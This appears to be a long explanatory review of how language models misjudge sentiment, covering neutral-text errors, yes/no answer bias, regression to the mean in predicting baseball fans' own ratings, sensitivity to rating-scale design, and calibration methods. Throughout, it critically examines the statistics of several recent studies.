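Chen and colleagues use "polarity association bias" to mean a stereotyped link between a word or situation and an emotion, which leads a model to overlook a text's neutral tone. One example is the post "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow." GPT-3.5 labeled it negative, and its explanation was that the speaker was not looking forward to a new week of work or school. On this account, the model links "Monday" to work or school, and these to an unpleasant feeling, although the writer mentions neither.

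The post is a debatable example, because people who say this on a Sunday are often sorry that the weekend is over. GPT-3.5 generated its explanation after the label, so the explanation may not describe how the model produced the label.

The researchers looked for such links in the whole dataset with LIWC, a program with lists of words for categories such as anger, family and work. A post's score for a category is the percentage of its words that are on that category's list. If "will" and "tomorrow" are on the list of future words, the Monday post scores 2/8, or 25%. The researchers grouped posts with similar scores, calculated how often a model misread the posts in each group, and correlated the scores with these error rates. Gemma called neutral posts positive more often when they had a higher percentage of leisure words (a correlation of 0.74), and DeepSeek called them negative more often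 when they had a higher percentage of work words (0.77).

These correlations look stronger than they are because each post was given its group's error rate. Suppose three equally large groups of posts have work scores of 5, 10 and 15, and a model calls 30%, 32% and 34% of their posts negative. The correlation between work score and group rate is 1, but the correlation between work score and the model's answers to individual posts is about 0.035.

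The method would probably also miss the association in the Monday post, because the post has no obvious work word and the researchers left out posts that scored zero for a category. They also acknowledge that their correlations don't show causation.

A better test changes only one word of the text. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put 1,319 different names into each of 450 sentences about politicians, a third of which were neutral. They asked seven models for the sentiment towards the politician. Every model's answers varied with the name in all six languages tested. Apart from words such as "his" and "her", only the name had changed, so associations with names can affect a sentiment label.

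Ordinary words also carry associations, though their effect on sentiment labels is less clear. People rate both "restore" and "cause" as neutral, but "restore" usually appears near good things and "cause" near bad ones. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and two other models match such words with plainly positive and negative ones. Overall, the models tended to match words like "restore" with positive words and words like "cause" with negative ones. But when the models rated the words directly, their ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly. The test used only four words of each kind, so it could have missed a modest difference.

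### People also disagree about what is neutral

Models may also misclassify neutral posts because their standard for "neutral" differs from the annotators'. Chen and colleagues' prompts list the three labels but don't define them. Even their fine-tuned RoBERTa, which misclassified 27% of the neutral tweets, misclassified 57% of the neutral Reddit comments. It had learned one group of annotators' standard for "neutral", but a different group labeled the Reddit comments.

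The two annotators for *NEPSEE* had the same instructions and gave opposite polarities to only 2.4% of the sentences. But their published counts imply that the first annotator labelled as positive or negative just over half of the sentences that the second called neutral. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the first annotator's error rate would be not far below GPT-4 Turbo's. Testing the second annotator's labels against the first's would give an error rate of only a little over a quarter.

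"Neutral" can also mean several things. In one of the Turkish reviews with this label, the reviewer warns that the clothes run small and calls the quality average, which is a mild opinion. In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026), the annotators labeled the sentence "I know many developers would like to have this" neutral, but most of the models labeled it positive. The models may have reacted to the word "like" or treated demand for a feature as a good sign.

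As with irony, examples in the prompt can help. In Schmitt and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini recognised between 28% and 74% of neutral German tweets, depending on the prompting method, and did best when the prompt included several examples. Chen and colleagues found little difference between their six prompts, but none of them contained examples.

### When "neutral" is not an option

Some tools allow only two answers. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested how this affects sentiment judgments. They had five models, including GPT-4o, judge 213 news headlines while playing survey respondents.

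| How the models answered | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Scale from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) | 39.9% |
| K or L, each meaning "positive" half the time | 24.6% |
| "Yes" for positive, "No" for negative | 23.2% |
| "No" for positive, "Yes" for negative | 59.3% |

On the scale, the models' ratings showed no significant overall bias compared with people's. With the letters K and L, which have no positive or negative meaning, the positive share fell by 15 points. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards "negative" when there are only two choices.

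Swapping the meanings of "Yes" and "No" tests whether the models favour one of the words. The positive share rose from 23.2% when "Yes" meant positive to 59.3% when "No" did, so the models also seem to have favoured the word "No". A lean towards "negative" alone should have kept the share low in both cases.

But the swap also changed the question from whether the headline was positive to whether it was negative. For a neutral headline, "No" is a correct answer to both questions. The percentages imply that the models answered "No" to both in at least 36% of cases. The prompts defined "No" as the opposite polarity, but the models may still have used the word in its ordinary sense. If so, part of the apparent bias is a sensible response to neutral headlines.

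Newer models also differ in how they handle such questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested models on moral dilemmas, varying the answer words, their printed order and the question separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference between the words, but with its reasoning switched off it favoured the affirmative verdict even when the answers were neutral labels such as A and B. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another worse.

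### Some models use "neutral" too often

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' labels for 2,000 GoEmotions comments with human labels. Each model labelled every comment 40 times and could choose "neutral" or any of the 27 emotions.

| Model | Use of "neutral" compared with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 |
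| GPT-5.4-mini | −12.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 |

Language models therefore differ in how often they misread neutral posts as emotional, and Qwen3-8B tended to do the opposite, misreading emotional posts as neutral. Fine-tuned classifiers can also do this. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier labeled 89 app reviews neutral, while human coders labeled 41 neutral.

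The GoEmotions annotators all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, partly agreed on 80.0%, and had no label in common on 6.3%. Inoshita and colleagues deliberately oversampled comments with full agreement or none, so the differences in the table might not be the same in a random sample.

Variation in a model's answers was a weak guide to which comments people disagreed about. Its correlation with variation in people's labels was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

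### Too strong in the middle, too weak at the ends

A model that calls a neutral post positive moves it away from the middle of the scale. A model that avoids extreme scores moves the strongest posts towards the middle. These are opposite errors, but they affect different posts, so the same model can make both. Here is an invented example on the 0 to 10 scale:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Text 6 |
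|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Model's score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The model scores all four neutral texts as positive or negative and underestimates the strength of sentiment in both strong ones. Yet its scores have almost the same standard deviation as the gold scores (2.4 and 2.3), so a researcher who compared only the spread would miss these errors. A model could produce this pattern if it gave moderate scores to texts with any hint of feeling and rarely used the ends of the scale.

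Models also exaggerate sentiment in texts that aren't neutral. In *Limitations in cultural context* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues compared models with native speakers of Chinese on 200 words and 225 sentences. The models matched people well on polarity but generally exaggerated intensity, especially for ironic sentences and for words about the senses. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' lack of bodily experience and to exaggerated language in their training data. A simpler explanation for the ironic sentences is that the models may have reversed the polarity of the literal words but kept their strength.

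### Could word associations explain literal readings of sarcasm?

The word "great" could raise the score of "Oh great, another meeting", just as "Monday" may have lowered the score of a neutral post. Another of Chen and colleagues' examples may show the same effect. GPT-3.5 labeled the headline "Millions Of Courageous Americans Overcoming Media Pressure To Be Thin" positive, citing courage and resilience. The gold label is "neutral", but the headline reads like satire, and if it is, the model took it literally.

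*NEPSEE* gives a clearer example. In one tweet, the writer offers Children's Day wishes to a prime minister. Girls who were victims had died without justice, and the writer blames the prime minister. Both annotators labeled the tweet negative, but a fine-tuned Nepali model labeled it positive. The paper attributes the error to the words of greeting, though it doesn't report testing the tweet without them.

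Word associations could just as easily lead a model to the right answer on a sarcastic post, since "meeting" may pull the sentiment score down. The number of errors a model makes on such posts therefore doesn't show whether it relies on associations. GPT-4o's mistakes on movie reviews didn't consistently match the literal sentiment of the words.

A useful test would vary the words and the situation separately. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for speech by altering recordings to preserve mainly the words or mainly the delivery. Qwen3-Omni was better at telling sarcastic clips from sincere ones when it had the words than when it had the delivery. This shows that the words affected its answers more than the tone of voice did, but not whether the model relied on their meaning or their associations.

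For written sarcasm, a researcher could put the same remark after different stories. A reader who understands the speaker might give the scores below.

| Story | "Good timing!" | "Perfect timing!" |
|---|---|---|
| The 9:02 train leaves at 9:02, just after the speaker boards | 7 | 9 |
| The speaker is there at 9:00, but the train leaves at 11:02 | 3 | 2 |
| The speaker oversleeps and gets there at 11:00, and the train leaves at 11:02 | 7 | 9 |

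If the words of praise determine a model's score, "perfect" should score higher than "good" after all three stories. If the model relies on an association between late trains and complaints, it should give low scores after both stories with a late train. To get the last story right, the model has to infer that the delay helped the speaker. A real test would need many such sets of stories, with newly written remarks as well as stock phrases, because a model may have learned that "perfect timing" is often sarcastic.

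## Ten thousand fan comments and their scores from 0 to 10

Most of the gold scores described so far came from readers, who can only guess how strongly a writer felt. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) used the writers' own scores in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, used about 10,000 comments by baseball fans to predict how each fan had rated the day from 0 to 10. On average, its predictions were too low for the happiest fans and too high for the unhappiest. Even the best possible predictor would make errors of this kind, because a comment never fully determines the score, so these errors alone don't show that the model avoids the ends of the scale.

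### The survey and the prompt

Five Major League Baseball teams surveyed fans after games between late March and late June 2025. The teams asked each fan to rate the overall experience, then repeated that score in a follow-up question about why the fan had chosen it. The mean score was 7.68, with 49% of fans giving a 9 or 10 and 7% giving 0, 1 or 2.

GPT-4.1 received only the comment and a prompt to estimate the fan's own rating using only evidence in the text. The prompt contained no examples and did not mention that most fans give high scores.

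All three researchers work for Dimension Labs, a company that sells software for analysing surveys and other text and lists "Predictive Scoring" among its features. They conclude that businesses should track predicted scores alongside real ones, which the company also wants its customers to do. But their detailed tables let readers check much of the argument.

### How close the guesses were

GPT-4.1 was within one point of the fan's score 67% of the time and exactly right 36% of the time. The 67% is only slightly better than the result of answering 9 every time, which would be within one point for 65% of fans because so many gave high scores.

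The correlation of 0.82 between guesses and scores is better evidence that GPT-4.1 used information in the comments. Its mean absolute error was 1.29 points, much lower than the 1.96 for the program that always answers 9. Its guesses were 0.96 points too low on average. Two runs of the model gave the same answer 87% of the time and almost never differed by more than a point.

| Fan's score | Comments | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Signed error |
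|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 714 | 62.9% | 1.34 | +1.20 |
| 3–6 | 1,736 | 49.4% | 1.61 | −1.23 |
| 7–8 | 3,027 | 53.5% | 1.86 | −1.64 |
| 9–10 | 4,951 | 83.2% | 0.81 | −0.76 |

The signed errors in the first and last rows point towards the middle of the scale. But GPT-4.1 was most accurate for fans who gave a 9 or 10 and least accurate in the two middle rows, which doesn't easily fit a simple claim that extreme scores are the hardest to judge.

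Scores of 0 are an exception. Only 34% of the guesses for fans who gave a 0 were within one point, the same as for fans who gave a 6. This is partly because only two answers, 0 and 1, are within one point of 0, while three are within one point of 6. But only two answers are within one point of 10 as well, and GPT-4.1 was within one point for 90% of the fans who gave that score.

These measures penalize near misses, such as a predicted 9 for a fan who gave a 10, less than accuracy does in the five-class tests. Fans who gave a 10 also tended to write comments that are easy to interpret, such as "11/10 amazing experience". Fans who gave a 7 often mixed praise and complaints, and the model has to estimate how they weighed them.

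### Regression to the mean

Suppose ten fans write almost the same comment, praising the game and grumbling about the queues. Their scores are 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10. A model can't tell these fans apart, so its best guess for all of them is the mean, 8. That guess is 2 points too low for the fan who gave a 10 and 2 points too high for the fan who gave a 6, even though the model isn't avoiding extreme scores.

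Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measures agree imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. This effect is larger when the agreement is weaker.

The size of the pull is easy to calculate for a linear predictor, which is a formula that adds up weighted features of the input. The best one is the one with the smallest average squared error. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show that if its predictions are plotted against the true values, the slope equals the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.82, the slope is 0.67, so for these fans

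$$\text{average guess} = 7.68 + 0.67 \times (\text{fan's score} - 7.68)$$

A score of 10 is 2.32 points above the mean. The predictor keeps 67% of that distance, so its average prediction for fans who gave a 10 is about 9.2, which is 0.8 too low. A score of 1 is 6.68 points below the mean, and the average prediction for those fans is about 3.2, which is 2.2 too high. These errors occur even though no change to the predictor's weights would improve it.

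The same pattern occurs outside language models. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* describes a program that estimates the age of children and young people from brain scans. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with real age and a slope of 0.77, close to the square of the correlation, 0.76. It slightly overestimated the ages of the youngest participants and slightly underestimated the ages of the oldest.

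Hong and colleagues publish signed errors from which GPT-4.1's average guess for each score can be calculated. The next table compares some of these averages with those of the best linear predictor.

| Fan's score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, average guess | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Best linear predictor, average guess | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |

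For comments the fans scored 0, 1 or 10, GPT-4.1's guesses were closer to the fans' scores than the linear predictor's would be. The slope of its guesses is about 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the linear predictor. Its largest errors were in the middle of the scale, where it guessed far too low. The comparison there is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, because fitting a linear predictor requires the fans' scores, which show that a typical fan gives about an 8.

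The slope and the correlation together imply that GPT-4.1's guesses had a standard deviation of about 2.9, compared with 2.6 for the fans' scores, so the guesses were slightly more spread out. Hong and colleagues call the guesses "compressed" and connect this with the compression that Licht and colleagues found in other scoring tasks, but that description is wrong by the usual meaning of the word.

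By contrast, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found real compression when two models scored scientific manuscripts. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Both models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

### When GPT-4.1 guessed 10

The errors at the ends come from grouping fans by the score they gave. When fans are grouped by the model's guess instead, regression to the mean doesn't distort the results for a good predictor. In the example of the ten fans, the model guesses 8 for everyone and their average score is 8. More generally, Lee and Chen note that under the standard assumptions, a linear predictor's errors average zero for any given input, but not for any given outcome.

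When GPT-4.1 guessed 10, the fans' average score was 9.9, so its 10s were almost always right. When it guessed 6, their average was 7.4, which again shows that it scored too low in the middle of the scale.

However, a model that guessed 10 only for the most ecstatic comments would easily pass the reverse check while still avoiding the end of the scale. To detect this, we can check how often the model guessed 10 when the fan gave a 10, which GPT-4.1 did 62% of the time. Some of the remaining fans presumably wrote comments that no reader would have taken for a 10.

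### What a score includes and a comment leaves out

Hong and colleagues argue that guesses and scores differ mostly because fans score the whole day but comment on what stood out, rather than because of error. A fan who liked the game, the seat and the company may write only about the parking. The score may also reflect years of loyalty to the team, which fans don't bother to mention in a survey. Forgetting can't explain the difference, since fans answer the two questions one after the other.

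One fan gave a 10 and wrote that everything was great but that parking cost $40 and was a "rip off". GPT-4.1 predicted a 5. Another fan arrived two hours early for a promotional jersey and was refused it for having the wrong type of ticket, but also gave a 10. GPT-4.1 predicted a 3 for that comment.

The basic idea is older than language models. *Seeing stars* (Pang and Lee, 2005), an early study of inferring a critic's rating from a review, quotes the film critic Dennis Schwartz, who warned readers that a review might leave out the overall impression that the grade was meant to capture. Independent evidence also supports the direction of the gap. *Write‐in comments in employee surveys* reports that most comments employees add to surveys are negative in tone, and that the negative ones are longer. Unhappy employees were also more likely to comment, so part of that result reflects who writes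 rather than what people choose to write about.

Comments aren't always harsher than scores, though. *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026) compared the text and the stars in 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka and found a mismatch in 18.6%. The text was less favourable than the stars in 53% of the mismatches and more favourable in 47%. The most common mismatch was a positive text with three stars. But the classifier used to judge the text was only 83% accurate in a test, so many of these mismatches could be classification errors.

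Some of the example comments also fit the explanation less well than Hong and colleagues suggest. One fan wrote, "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and GPT-4.1 guessed 2. The researchers treat the 10 as the verdict and the 2 as a reaction to losing, but the survey question named the game and its date, so 2 was arguably the better answer. Another fan, accused of stealing and threatened by security, gave a 9 and said the team had "lost a fan for life". The fan may have been rating the rest of the day generously, but a slip or a misread scale seems at least as likely.

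In a third, sarcastic example, a fan gave a 10 and wrote, "I appreciated waiting in the long concession lines. Loved the strain in my neck". GPT-4.1 guessed 3, and Hong and colleagues write that it read the surface complaint. But the comment is praise on the surface, and the complaint is its sarcastic meaning. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have interpreted the sarcasm correctly, though the test counted its answer as an error of 7 points. The fan may have loved the day anyway, or the 10 may have been sarcastic too.

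### A new prompt and two other models

If missing information causes the gap, a better prompt or a different model shouldn't close it. The same three researchers tested this in *The signal is the ceiling* (2026). In a new prompt, they told the model to rely on an explicit overall verdict if the comment contained one, otherwise to weigh the positives against the negatives, and not to penalise a minor complaint too heavily in a strongly positive comment. They also asked for a rationale, but only after the score, so writing it couldn't improve the score.

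| Model and prompt | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Signed error | Guessed 10 for fans who gave a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, new prompt | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 | 68% |
| GPT-5.2, new prompt | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, new prompt | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 | 12% |

The new prompt improved GPT-4.1's results slightly, but switching to GPT-5.2 made them worse. Hong and colleagues advise companies to work on the prompt before paying for a newer model. Their experiment doesn't fully support this advice, because they wrote the new prompt after studying earlier errors and never ran GPT-5.2 with the original one. A prompt written to address GPT-5.2's errors might have done better. Neither model is among OpenAI's latest as of December 2026.

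The last column has the clearest sign in either paper of a model avoiding an extreme. Among fans who gave a 10, GPT-4.1-mini guessed 10 for only 12% and 9 for 65%, while GPT-4.1 guessed 10 for 68%. Both models had the same prompt and comments, so missing information can't explain the difference. GPT-4.1-mini also avoided the bottom of the scale, coming within one point for only 10% of the fans who gave a 0. Comparing two models on the same texts is therefore a better test for avoidance than the signed error at the ends, because regression to the mean produces that error anyway.

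### What the new prompt corrected

Hong and colleagues attribute part of the gap to language models' tendency to give negative words too much weight, and the rest to information that the comment leaves out. They think the new prompt partly corrected the first problem. To show where the prompt helped, they sorted the comments using a list of positive and negative words.

| Words in the comment | Comments | Original prompt, within one point | New prompt, within one point |
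|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 83% | 86% |
| Positive and negative | 767 | 68% | 68% |
| Neither | 4,189 | 55% | 58% |
| Negative only | 801 | 42% | 44% |

If the prompt worked by stopping small complaints from outweighing praise, it should have helped most with comments that contain both. But those are the only comments where the rounded figures show no gain. There are few of them, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but the pattern doesn't fit this explanation.

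A simpler explanation is that the new prompt made GPT-4.1 give higher scores in general. Its mean absolute error fell from 0.52 to 0.42 for fans who gave a 10 and rose from 1.86 to 2.00 for fans who gave a 0. Since far more fans gave a 10 than a 0, any general increase in its scores would raise overall agreement.

The evidence that Hong and colleagues cite for the tendency itself is also thin. It comes from Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, in which open models marked students' essays. The models tended to mark lower than people, most severely on grammar and on conventions such as punctuation. Strictness about such mistakes is weak evidence of how a model would score a complaint about parking. When the prompt contained the full marking guidelines, the signed error of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, shrank from −0.39 to −0.05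 for overall essay scores, although Hong and colleagues write that the low marking persisted whatever the prompt. Kucia and colleagues did not investigate what caused the harshness.

### Does the text set a ceiling?

The second paper's title refers to its main conclusion, that the comment itself limits how accurate any model can be. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 was within one point of the score for 86% of the comments with only positive words and 44% of those with only negative words. That gap of 42 percentage points is more than twenty times the difference between the better combinations of prompt and model.

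This comparison shows that some comments are much harder than others, but not that GPT-4.1 did as well as possible on the hard ones. In an exam, marks can differ far more between easy and hard questions than between two pupils, and a third pupil might still get the hard questions right.

There must be some limit to how accurate the guesses can be, because fans who write similar comments give different scores. But missing information alone can't make guesses too low on average. It pulls high guesses down and low guesses up, as with the best linear predictor, whose average guess equals the fans' average score. GPT-4.1's guesses were 0.96 points too low on average. Fans' habit of writing about what went wrong could explain why a literal reader would guess low, but the task was to predict the score the fan would give, and a model that had learned of this habit could allow for it. At least this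 average error can be corrected, and in their first paper Hong and colleagues recommend adjusting the scores afterwards.

They also acknowledge that they did not run a causal test of their explanation. They suggest rewriting comments to make the complaints more or less prominent and checking whether the model's guesses change. That would show what influences the model, but not whether fans' scores reflect something missing from their comments.

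A more direct check would be to have people guess the scores from the same comments, which neither paper did. If careful readers also reached a correlation of about 0.82, the comments would probably contain little information that GPT-4.1 had missed. If they reached 0.90, it would have missed some. In a small test of this kind in 2005, Pang and Lee read pairs of reviews by the same critic and judged which was more favourable. They were always right when the ratings differed by at least a star and a half, and right 69% of the time when they differed by half a star, compared with 33% for guessing. So readers can detect fairly small differences in a writer's score, at least from a full-length review by a professional critic. Nobody has measured how well they do with short fan comments about a baseball game.

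## How the rating scale changes the scores at its ends

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored the baseball fans' comments on the same scale, so the scale can't explain why one gave far more 10s than the other. But a researcher who uses a different scale can get different scores from the same model. The scale can allow decimals or only whole numbers, have three points or twenty-one, and put neutral at 0 or at 5. In a test of models from 2026, changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average. Models also tend to reuse a few numbers, which aren't always in the middle of the scale, so models don't simply avoid the ends.

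### One text on four scales

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested sixteen scales on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. The models scored 5,000 movie reviews for sentiment, 5,000 online comments for toxicity and 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning. The scales combined four lengths (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), two formats (whole numbers or decimals) and two kinds of numbering (signed or unsigned). Signed scales are centred on 0 (such as −5 to +5), and unsigned scales have no negative numbers (such as 0 to 10).

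To compare scores from different scales, the researchers converted them all to a range from 0 to 1. If $r$ is the score and the scale runs from $a$ to $b$, the converted score is

$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

Here are some invented scores for the review sentence "The plot drags."

| Scale | Score | Converted score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.00 | Negative |
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 0.25 | Negative |
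| 0 to 10 | 3 | 0.30 | Negative |
| 0 to 20 | 7 | 0.35 | Neutral |

A converted score below 1/3 counts as negative, one above 2/3 as positive, and anything in between as neutral. All four original scores are sensible ratings for "somewhat negative", but the converted scores range from 0 to 0.35.

Jo and colleagues compared only pairs of scales that differ in one feature and measured the difference in two ways. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a text's two converted scores. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts that change category. In the example, going from the 1-to-3 scale to the 1-to-5 scale moves the score by 0.25 but leaves it negative. Going from 0–10 to 0–20 moves it by only 0.05 but makes it neutral.

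### How far the scores moved

Changing one feature moved the converted scores by 0.085 to 0.098 on average and put 18% to 20% of texts in a different category. Sentiment was the most stable of the three tasks, with 8% to 10% of reviews changing category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments scored for toxicity.

The low figure for sentiment may reflect the reviews more than the models. Most of the reviews had clearly positive or clearly negative scores, far from the category boundaries. The category measure also misses most changes at the ends of the scale. A review whose converted score falls from 1.00 to 0.70 has lost more than half of its distance from neutral, but it still counts as positive. So the 8% to 10% figure roughly measures how often the polarity changed and shows very little about intensity.

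Rounding also accounts for some of the movement. A rater whose opinion stays at 0.80 has to choose between 0.5 and 1 on a three-point scale. The next table compares the observed effect of switching between decimals and whole numbers with the effect rounding alone would have if the true scores were spread evenly. The rounding figures are calculations, not results from the paper.

| Scale | Average shift, observed | Average shift, rounding alone | Category changes, observed | Category changes, rounding alone |
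|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.146 | 0.125 | 18–20% | 17% |
| 21 points | 0.078 | 0.013 | 18–20% | 2% |

Rounding could explain nearly all of the change in scores on the three-point scale but very little of it on the 21-point scale, so there the models must have placed the same texts differently. Some of that difference could be ordinary variation between runs, because the three open models drew their answers at random in proportion to their probability. Jo and colleagues did not subtract the change that would occur if a model scored a text twice on the same scale.

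When rating toxicity on signed scales with decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the most toxic third of the scale, compared with 12% to 22% on the unsigned versions. They apparently used 0 for "not toxic", although the prompt assigned that meaning to the lowest number. A harmless comment scored 0 on a scale from −5 to +5 converts to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as moderately toxic. A 0 in the middle makes more sense for sentiment, which has two opposite poles.

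People are sensitive to a scale's numbering as well. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10.

Giving the models detailed rubrics did not make their scores more stable. The sentiment rubric had them score the reviewer's verdict, emotional tone, strength of language and recommendation before giving an overall score. Averaged over tasks and models, both kinds of sensitivity stayed within 0.007 of their values without a rubric. This suggests that the instability comes less from vague criteria than from how a model turns a judgement into a number. More reasoning reduced the average shift slightly, by between 0.006 and 0.016 in the three open models.

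### Favourite numbers

Licht and colleagues found a related problem when they had models score political texts from 1 to 9. The scores clustered on a few numbers, which they call "heaping". Llama 3.3 70B scored most campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity, so it used the bottom of the scale often but avoided the top. When scoring survey answers about immigration for fear, two Llama models gave 6 most often.

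Training data may help explain why models favor some numbers. Licht and colleagues point out that "25 percent" appears about five million times in one large training collection, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" each appear about a million times. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. But nobody has shown that training data explains why Llama preferred 8 to 9.

One remedy is to use the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings instead of the most likely one. This usually helped, but it made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B, which put almost all its probability on a single number, so the average was close to that number. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B distributed its probability more evenly, so averaging spread its scores out more.

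### Comparing two texts at a time

Another remedy is to ask the model which of two texts is stronger and turn its choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If texts $i$ and $j$ have scores $z_i$ and $z_j$, the probability that $i$ wins the comparison is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

The order of the two texts and the labels "1" and "2" can both affect the answer. Licht and colleagues therefore ran each comparison four times, once for each combination of order and labels. In one of their examples, the model gave a text probabilities of 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 of being the stronger one. The average is 0.688, so that text counts as the stronger one, although the model would have chosen the other text in the version that gave 0.301.

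Comparisons have no top score for a model to avoid, but texts at the ends of the scale are still hard to score. Under the formula, a text is certain to win only if its score is infinitely far above the other's, so a text that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score. Researchers often add a penalty that keeps such a score closer to the others. Comparisons also don't show where neutral is, because a model can correctly pick the angrier of two reviews without indicating whether the other is angry at all. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since 100 texts form 4,950 pairs, although researchers can use a sample.

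In *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, Amin, Mao and colleagues had already used comparisons to test how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked texts by sentiment and emotional intensity. They expected a model asked for a number to favour evenly spaced values such as 0.1 and 0.2. They also thought it unfair to compare its numbers with those of a classifier trained on the dataset's own scale. This disadvantage may have hurt ChatGPT on Yelp's five-star ratings. The two models beat the trained classifiers on comparisons, though the classifiers were fairly simple.

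### Which method worked best

Licht and colleagues tested the methods on fear in the survey answers, negativity in the advertisements and grandstanding in speeches to US congressional committees. The reference scores came from people comparing pairs of texts. In the table, the first number in each cell is the rank correlation with these scores, which measures how well a method orders the texts. The second is the root mean squared error (on a scale from 0 to 1), which gives large errors extra weight.

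| Method | Fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted average | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, comparisons | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |

Qwen's prompts included five examples. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, was trained on pairs of texts to give a higher score to the one people had judged stronger. After training, it scores each text separately.

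The weighted average ordered the texts better than comparisons did in all three tasks, and Licht and colleagues recommend it over comparisons for prompted models. But comparisons gave smaller errors on fear and grandstanding. One likely reason is that the reference scores also came from comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model, so the two sets of scores would tend to have a similar spread. The weighted average is the better choice here for researchers who only need to rank texts, but it's unclear from these results which method is better for measuring how far apart the texts are.

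Fine-tuning gave the best order in two of the three tasks. This took 2,000 human comparisons, which many users of sentiment analysis don't have.

Some of the remaining errors are in the reference scores. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of survey answers on which Qwen's order and the reference order strongly disagreed, and four people compared them again without knowing which order came from Qwen. Their combined judgement favoured Qwen's order in most cases.

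### Correcting star ratings with a few labels

A company may have only a few dozen reviews with known ratings. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, use such a set to correct a model's scores without changing the model. Their method starts with the probabilities that the model gives to each rating and adjusts them with five numbers:

- the temperature reduces the model's overconfidence;
- the offset moves all ratings up or down;
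- the gain stretches or shrinks the scale;
- the concentration controls how widely the corrected probabilities spread around a rating;
- the strength controls how much the result depends on the model rather than on how common each rating is.

The offset and gain do the work at the ends. If the ratings are numbered from 0 (one star) to 4 (five stars), a model's rating $y$ moves to

$$c = s \times y + d$$

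where $s$ is the gain and $d$ the offset. Suppose a model gives two stars to one-star reviews, four stars to five-star reviews and three stars to those in the middle. Its ratings are 1, 2 and 3 where the correct ones are 0, 2 and 4. A gain of 2 and an offset of −2 correct all of them. Simply trusting the model less can't do this, because it only blends the model's answer with the overall frequencies.

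Wang and colleagues tested CORDIAL on Amazon reviews and on transcripts of people talking in videos, using four open models from 2024. They measured log loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the right answer. With 5 to 100 labels, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests. A less restricted method, with 30 or more numbers to estimate, did better only with 500 to 2,000 labels.

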